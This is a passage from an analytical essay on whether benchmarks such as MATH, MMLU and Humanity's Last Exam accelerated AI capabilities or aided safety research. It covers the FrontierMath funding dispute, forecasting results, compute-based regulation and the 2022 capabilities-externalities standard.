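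Minerva's results give some idea of how well other tests could have replaced MATH. This table shows how the largest versions of PaLM and Minerva performed when they answered each question once.

| Test | PaLM (%) | Minerva (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| University problems collected by the Minerva team | 7.1 | 17.6 | 10.5 |
| Science and mathematics subjects in MMLU | 58.7 | 63.9 | 5.2 |
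| GSM8K | 56.5 | 58.8 | 2.3 |

The largest models' GSM8K scores hardly improved, but the score for the versions with 62 billion parameters rose by 19 points, from 33.0 to 52.4 per cent. GSM8K could therefore still have shown the researchers that their training data worked. They also built a useful test of their own. MATH scores improved more dramatically, but they probably could have developed Minerva without it.

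Research on step-by-step feedback supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using school-level problems, and found that both led to similar accuracy. In OpenAI's later study, Lightman and colleagues found a large advantage for feedback on steps on MATH. They used harder problems, a more capable model and much more feedback, and they think the amount of feedback best explains why the two studies disagree. If they are right, enough feedback might have revealed the advantage on easier problems too.

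Even a good substitute would not cancel out the effect of the original if it arrived later. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{time gained} \approx \text{share of work that depended on the test} \times \text{delay before a substitute}$$

Suppose a quarter of the work on mathematical reasoning depended on MATH, and an equally good replacement would have appeared eight months later. The field would then have gained about two months. The quarter is an invented figure, and the seven months between MATH and GSM8K are only a rough guide to how long a replacement would have taken, because GSM8K is easier and a closer match could have taken longer.

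### Computing power and the counterfactual

A different argument for a small effect is that progress depends mainly on computing power. Ren and colleagues estimated the number of calculations used to train each model as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would need about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ calculations. Among base models, the rank correlation between this estimate and the capabilities score was 96.5 per cent.

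Hendrycks concluded from a similar figure, in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that differences between training recipes seem to matter little overall and that the "secret sauce" inside AI companies is fairly minimal. If he is right, a test that helps a developer choose a better recipe can't speed up progress very much.

However, the capabilities score combines twelve benchmarks, so it can hide large differences in particular skills. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1 per cent on MATH, while the largest PaLM, with more than 60 times as many parameters, scored 8.8 per cent. Computing power measures how much training a model has had and doesn't reflect differences in training data.

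The correlation also wouldn't reveal any benefit that all developers shared. If every company used MMLU to improve its training data and every model gained ten points as a result, scores would correlate just as strongly with computing power. Comparing models that were all built after these tests came out can't show what would have happened without the tests.

Benchmarks also affect computing power if good scores help companies raise money for chips. Hendrycks himself said that a lack of data was the obstacle to more capable AI that worried him most, and that changing the types of training data was more promising than redesigning the network. MATH and AMPS supplied the kind of specialised data that such a change would need.

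Some of the best arguments on both sides come from the group itself. Hendrycks's emphasis on computing power suggests that the tests made little difference, while Ren and colleagues describe benchmarks as an implicit competition that shapes researchers' efforts and incentives. Both could be right if benchmarks have more influence on which skills improve than on how fast models improve overall. Even then, MATH would have advanced one valuable skill. It is also hard to argue that better safety benchmarks would redirect the field while assuming that popular capability benchmarks did not.

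### The FrontierMath dispute

The dispute over FrontierMath was about whether its creators had helped one developer in particular. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, announced the test in November 2024. Its problems were new and unpublished, and models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2 per cent of them, according to Fortune (2025). In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. OpenAI's funding of the test became public only after that announcement.

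An Epoch contractor objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The contractor said most people had believed that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports the post's claim that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. The contractor argued that contributors should be told when their work might be used to advance capabilities, so they can decide whether to take part.

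The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, or checking a model's performance during development. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could benefit from comparing versions of a model on difficult questions whose answers its rivals didn't have. There is no public proof that it did so.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed much of the complaint. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions. For another 50, which Epoch was still finishing, OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

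Epoch defended itself by saying that a test of this quality is expensive to make, and that it had approached several funders before agreeing to work with OpenAI. It apologised for poor communication and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, had said that the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding earlier. But according to Epoch's statement, this restriction covered public announcements, and Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, which was much of the information they needed.

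Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported o3's result accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on the withheld problems. Epoch has since received money for FrontierMath from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a $70,000 grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve the benchmark.

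FrontierMath raises a different problem from MATH, which anyone could download. A public dataset gives no company a secret advantage, and its contributors know that developers can use it. But a public dataset could speed up overall AI progress more than a private one, because every developer can train on it.

### What can be estimated

Researchers can measure how much a dataset improves a particular model, and they have done this for MATH in a few cases. Its worked solutions produced a gain of 0.6 points in 2021, and training Minerva on MATH produced no gain in 2022. A developer could repeat the experiment on a current model by training two versions with the same computing power, one on data derived from MATH and one on other mathematics, and comparing their scores on a new exam. Giving both versions equal practice with the exam's format would help separate mathematical ability from test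 preparation.

There is no comparable way to measure how much MATH, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam sped up the field by giving developers targets or attracting money. All the major developers had access to the same tests, so there is no group without access to compare them with. Developers also rarely publish their full training data or explain which scores led them to choose one training method over another.

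On the available evidence, MATH probably brought progress in mathematical reasoning forward by months, not years. Its problems were mostly available already, GSM8K followed within seven months, and Google made its large gain with other training data. This estimate is a judgement, and it would be too low if PRM800K or reinforcement learning on MATH problems gave researchers ideas they would otherwise have taken much longer to find. There isn't enough evidence to make even a rough estimate for MMLU or Humanity's Last Exam.

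## What did safety gain from the capability tests?

The capability tests gave safety researchers a common way to measure what models can do, and in 2022 two of them showed that AI was improving much faster than forecasters expected. There is little sign that laws or developers' safety frameworks depend on the scores. The tests may also have brought Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety influence, but the evidence is circumstantial. By the group's own standard, published in 2022, MATH fails as safety research, and MMLU probably does too.

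### The researchers' reasons

Hendrycks said in his 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution that MMLU grew out of an attempt to write a harder ethics test. Language models were starting to do well on the everyday moral questions he had been collecting, so he turned to harder ones from tort and criminal law. Those were hard for the models, and he then decided to include almost any exam that people take. He estimated that MMLU has about 2,000 legal questions, which would be an eighth of the total.

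In the MMLU paper, Hendrycks and colleagues give a safety reason for testing models on law and moral scenarios. They thought a system would need to do well on such tasks to be aligned with human values. GPT-3 did little better than guessing on them, which they called worrying, and they urged other researchers to raise the scores. When they gave one small model extra training on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, its score on professional law rose from 32.8 to 36.1 per cent.

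That argument has limits. Hendrycks and Mazeika note in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent is not necessarily honest or kind. Ren and colleagues' results for ETHICS also suggest that these scores would have improved without special effort.

The other reasons in the MMLU paper have little to do with safety. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test that was not only harder but also broad enough to expose blind spots, since models were being trained on huge amounts of specialised text that no test covered. MMLU soon exposed a weakness in science and mathematics, and Hendrycks said in the interview that this result led the group to collect MATH. That dataset helped developers fix the weakness.

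The MATH paper is more openly about progress. Hendrycks and colleagues call mathematics a good testbed for problem solving and say that solving the dataset would have "profound practical and intellectual significance". They come closest to giving a safety reason when they suggest that models trained on worked solutions would write out their own, which would make their answers easier to interpret. Phan and colleagues say they released Humanity's Last Exam to inform research and policymaking.

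The three papers became famous for their accuracy scores, but they also measure how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, which is a safety property in its own right. On some MMLU subjects, GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by 24 percentage points. On MATH, the largest GPT-2 was often almost 100 per cent confident. It was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

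Hendrycks gave a more ambitious reason in the interview. The world might one day want to limit how fast AI improves, for example to a threefold or tenfold gain each year instead of a hundredfold one. That would require measuring the gains, and once AI systems had overtaken people, the tests would need questions harder than people can answer. But he was describing a different project, a set of computer-generated pattern puzzles with a known simplest solution. MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam could not be used this way, because people had to know the answers to write the questions. Percentages are also a poor unit for such a limit, since a model that scores 40 is not twice as capable as one that scores 20.

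The interviewer also asked what responsibilities benchmark writers have, and Hendrycks said that developers should not try to raise their scores on every test. For example, he wanted scores to stay low on a virology test, then in preparation, in which a model sees a picture of a laboratory bench and has to say what to do next. The description fits the VCT, on which models now score far above human experts. He also mentioned tests that might reward cybercrime, but not tests of general knowledge or mathematics. He admitted that people in the field "haven't been thinking that much about the ethics of these benchmarks", largely because chatbots could not yet do much harm.

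### The 2021 forecasting contest

Steinhardt used MMLU and MATH to find out how well people could predict AI progress. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach on MMLU, MATH and two other benchmarks by the middle of each year from 2022 to 2025. One of the others tested whether models could recognise actions in videos, and the other tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering with the pictures.

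A few months earlier, the MATH paper had projected that reaching 40 per cent would take an impossibly large model. The forecasters instead expected 52 per cent by 2025. Steinhardt wrote that he had thought MATH would stay hard for some time, and that the forecasts had changed his mind considerably. Yet the forecasts were still far too low. The table compares the central forecasts for June 2022 with the results, which Steinhardt discussed in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

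| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13 | 50 | 37 |
| MMLU | 57 | 68 | 11 |

Both results were so high that the forecasters had thought them very unlikely. MATH had almost reached the level they expected three years later.

The MMLU result may look more surprising than it was. One forecaster commented on the post that Hypermind's software had limited how much uncertainty people could express. He thought there was a 40 per cent chance that, without the limit, his 90 per cent range would have included the MMLU result. He was fairly sure the MATH result would still have been above his range. Another reader pointed out that the forecasters had little evidence to use, since the only published MATH scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Those models had not used the techniques behind Minerva's winning score.

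Progress fell short of the forecasts in only one of the four areas, robustness to tampered images. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that capability was advancing quickly while safety lagged. One image test is weak evidence about safety in general. Still, this is a good example of how a capability test can help safety research, because he needed scores for both capability and safety to make the comparison.

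The surprise changed how Steinhardt worked. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for MMLU and MATH a year ahead. He reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. AI experts in a separate forecasting tournament also did fairly well. So at least some researchers learned to expect faster progress. Developers, funders or governments that changed their plans because of the 2022 results are much harder to find.

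Hendrycks believes that public tests can also correct a bias among academics. In the interview he said that researchers tended to understate what language models could do because earlier periods of hype had ended badly, and that this was one reason ChatGPT surprised the world. A difficult test with a published score makes understatement harder, but ChatGPT still surprised most people when it came out, two years after MMLU.

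### Laws and safety frameworks

Developers generally set safety thresholds using tests of specific dangers. The clearest examples from Hendrycks's group are WMDP, the VCT and MASK. A score on MMLU or Humanity's Last Exam is less useful for this purpose because it doesn't show what kind of harm a model could cause. A model might gain ten points by learning more history and law without becoming any better at virology.

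Lawmakers have mostly relied on computing power to decide which models to regulate. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below that limit, using criteria that include benchmark results, but the Act doesn't name a benchmark. Hendrycks himself worked on SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

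Computing power has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and can't raise or lower it by preparing a model for a test. It also predicts benchmark scores well, as Ren and colleagues found with a capabilities score that included MMLU and MATH. The tests therefore provide some support for these laws, although their analysis came out after the EU had adopted its threshold.

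A limit on computing power would miss a model that became more capable through better data or methods, as Minerva did in mathematics. Capability tests could detect that improvement, which makes them potentially useful to regulators, though this use is mostly hypothetical so far.

### Access and influence

Hendrycks has unusual access for someone who runs a safety nonprofit. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed his Center's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By the time of the interview, he was also advising xAI. He mentioned that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had described MMLU as roughly an undergraduate-level test of knowledge and skill.

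The benchmarks probably helped. Developers had been using MMLU and MATH for years, and a warning from someone whose tests they rely on may be harder to dismiss. But this is an inference, and there are other explanations for his standing. In September 2024 his most cited paper was the one on GELU, followed by a 2019 benchmark for the robustness of image classifiers. Open Philanthropy, a funder with an interest in AI safety, was already supporting him when he wrote the MMLU paper. The chief executives may also have had their own reasons for signing the statement.

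If the benchmarks brought Hendrycks influence, the most likely benefit to safety is xAI's use of the group's safety tools. Nobody outside xAI can say whether the company would have adopted them if he had never written MMLU.

### The standard the group set in 2022

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that safety research can make AI more dangerous if it also makes models more capable. They call this side effect a capabilities externality. If two improved versions of a model are equally safe by some measure but one is more capable, they prefer the less capable version because its effect on overall safety is clearer.

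They ask researchers for differential progress. One way to write it is

$$\text{differential progress} = \Delta S - \Delta S_{\text{default}}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the gain in safety and $\Delta S_{\text{default}}$ is the gain that would normally come with the same increase in capability. Suppose that ordinary models gain one point of safety for every two points of capability. A method that adds 6 points of safety and 4 of capability makes 4 points of differential progress, since 2 of the 6 would have come anyway. A method that adds 6 points of safety and 12 of capability makes none.

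Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure both effects, using a safety test and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy at classifying photographs. They say more cautious researchers should try not to increase capability at all. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the same case in 2022 in a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety, one of which is titled "Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities".

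The 2022 paper also includes a questionnaire for safety researchers, with several completed examples. The one for Jiminy Cricket, the group's earlier set of text games for testing moral behaviour, shows how seriously the group took small side effects. It disclosed that it had made a widely used software library run GPT-2 faster, but judged the effect minor because other tools offered similar gains. It also noted that its games overlapped with an existing collection, so it had added few new environments for developing the raw abilities of AI agents.

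That defence does not apply to MMLU and MATH, which were new tests of raw ability. The group did not publish a questionnaire for either of them. The table answers four of the questionnaire's questions for each test, with answers inferred from their papers. A "yes" is a warning sign.

| Question, in brief | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? | Yes, answering questions | Yes, mathematical reasoning |
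| Does it help research towards general goals such as reasoning? | Yes, as a measure and a target | Yes, and it supplies training data |
| Is the ability closely linked to general intelligence or education? | Yes, most questions resemble academic or professional exams | Probably, since the problems come from school competitions |
| Does any safety benefit come through greater capability? | Partly, through knowledge of law and morality | Mostly, through clearer reasoning |

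Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote these questions for safety papers, after MMLU and MATH had come out. The group could reply that the two tests were never safety research, though that would be an awkward defence for Hendrycks, who says he was already concentrating on safety by then. Humanity's Last Exam is harder to excuse, because it came out more than two years after the questions.

### Is measuring capability the same as advancing it?

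A test does not make a model more capable by itself, and managing the risks requires knowing what models can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that projects can reduce risk indirectly, for example by improving monitoring tools or the judgement of an organisation's leaders. A capability test could plausibly help with both.

The 2022 standard requires capability tests, because a researcher who claims to have made a language model safer without making it more capable has to measure its capability. Li and colleagues used MMLU for this when they checked their unlearning method, and Ren and colleagues included MMLU and MATH in their capabilities score. This use is the best-documented benefit of the two tests to safety research. But the other ten benchmarks in that score were made by other people, so safety researchers would have had tests to use without MMLU and MATH.

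The same 2022 paper contains the main argument against the tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend creating safety benchmarks because good benchmarks make a goal concrete and "spur large community research efforts". By the same reasoning, capability benchmarks should encourage research on capabilities. Hendrycks also said in the interview that MMLU would stop being "a guide for frontier development" once models reached about 90 per cent, which implies that developers had been using it as one.

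MATH clearly fails the standard. Its creators supplied training data, called for new algorithms and hoped for higher scores, but did not claim a matching gain in safety. MMLU is a closer case because it came with very little training data and safety researchers have made good use of it. But the standard puts the burden of proof on the researcher, and nobody has shown that MMLU did more for safety than for capability.

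By 2024, Hendrycks was applying a looser rule in practice than the 2022 standard. His examples of scores that developers should not try to raise all involved weapons or crime, so the looser rule allows MMLU and MATH. Under the 2022 standard, safety researchers should try to avoid improving general reasoning as a side effect of their work, even if the improvement has no obvious link to weapons.

### Does safety research need more capable models?

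Some researchers reject the 2022 standard because they think certain safety problems can be studied only in models that reason well. Process supervision is a good example. Lightman and colleagues presented it partly as a safety method, and they showed its advantage by using a strong model on hard problems from MATH, so on this view the benchmark made a safety experiment possible.

Hendrycks and Mazeika were not persuaded by this objection in 2022. They replied that there were already plenty of neglected safety problems to work on, while capability research was attracting more than enough people. They thought safety researchers could wait for others to build better models and then study them.

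MACHIAVELLI supports both sides. Hendrycks said in the interview that few people were using it because models were not yet good enough at acting as agents. The group had designed the test for more capable systems and could not learn much from it until those systems existed. But others were already building them, so the group didn't need to speed up their development.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also discuss a more ambitious version of the objection, in which a company with good intentions builds powerful AI first to keep it out of worse hands. They doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead. Even if one could, they think the money might reduce risk more if it went to safety research. The objection is about companies that build models, so it does little to justify a university group that writes tests for all of them.

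The claim that capability research is already well supplied also weakens the case against MMLU and MATH. If developers were going to improve their models anyway, safety researchers had little need to write capability tests, but they also did limited harm by writing them. The main drawback would be losing time they could have spent on something else. MMLU took little time to build. Hendrycks recalled that, once he had decided to include other exams, the group assembled the dataset by copying and pasting questions for about a month.
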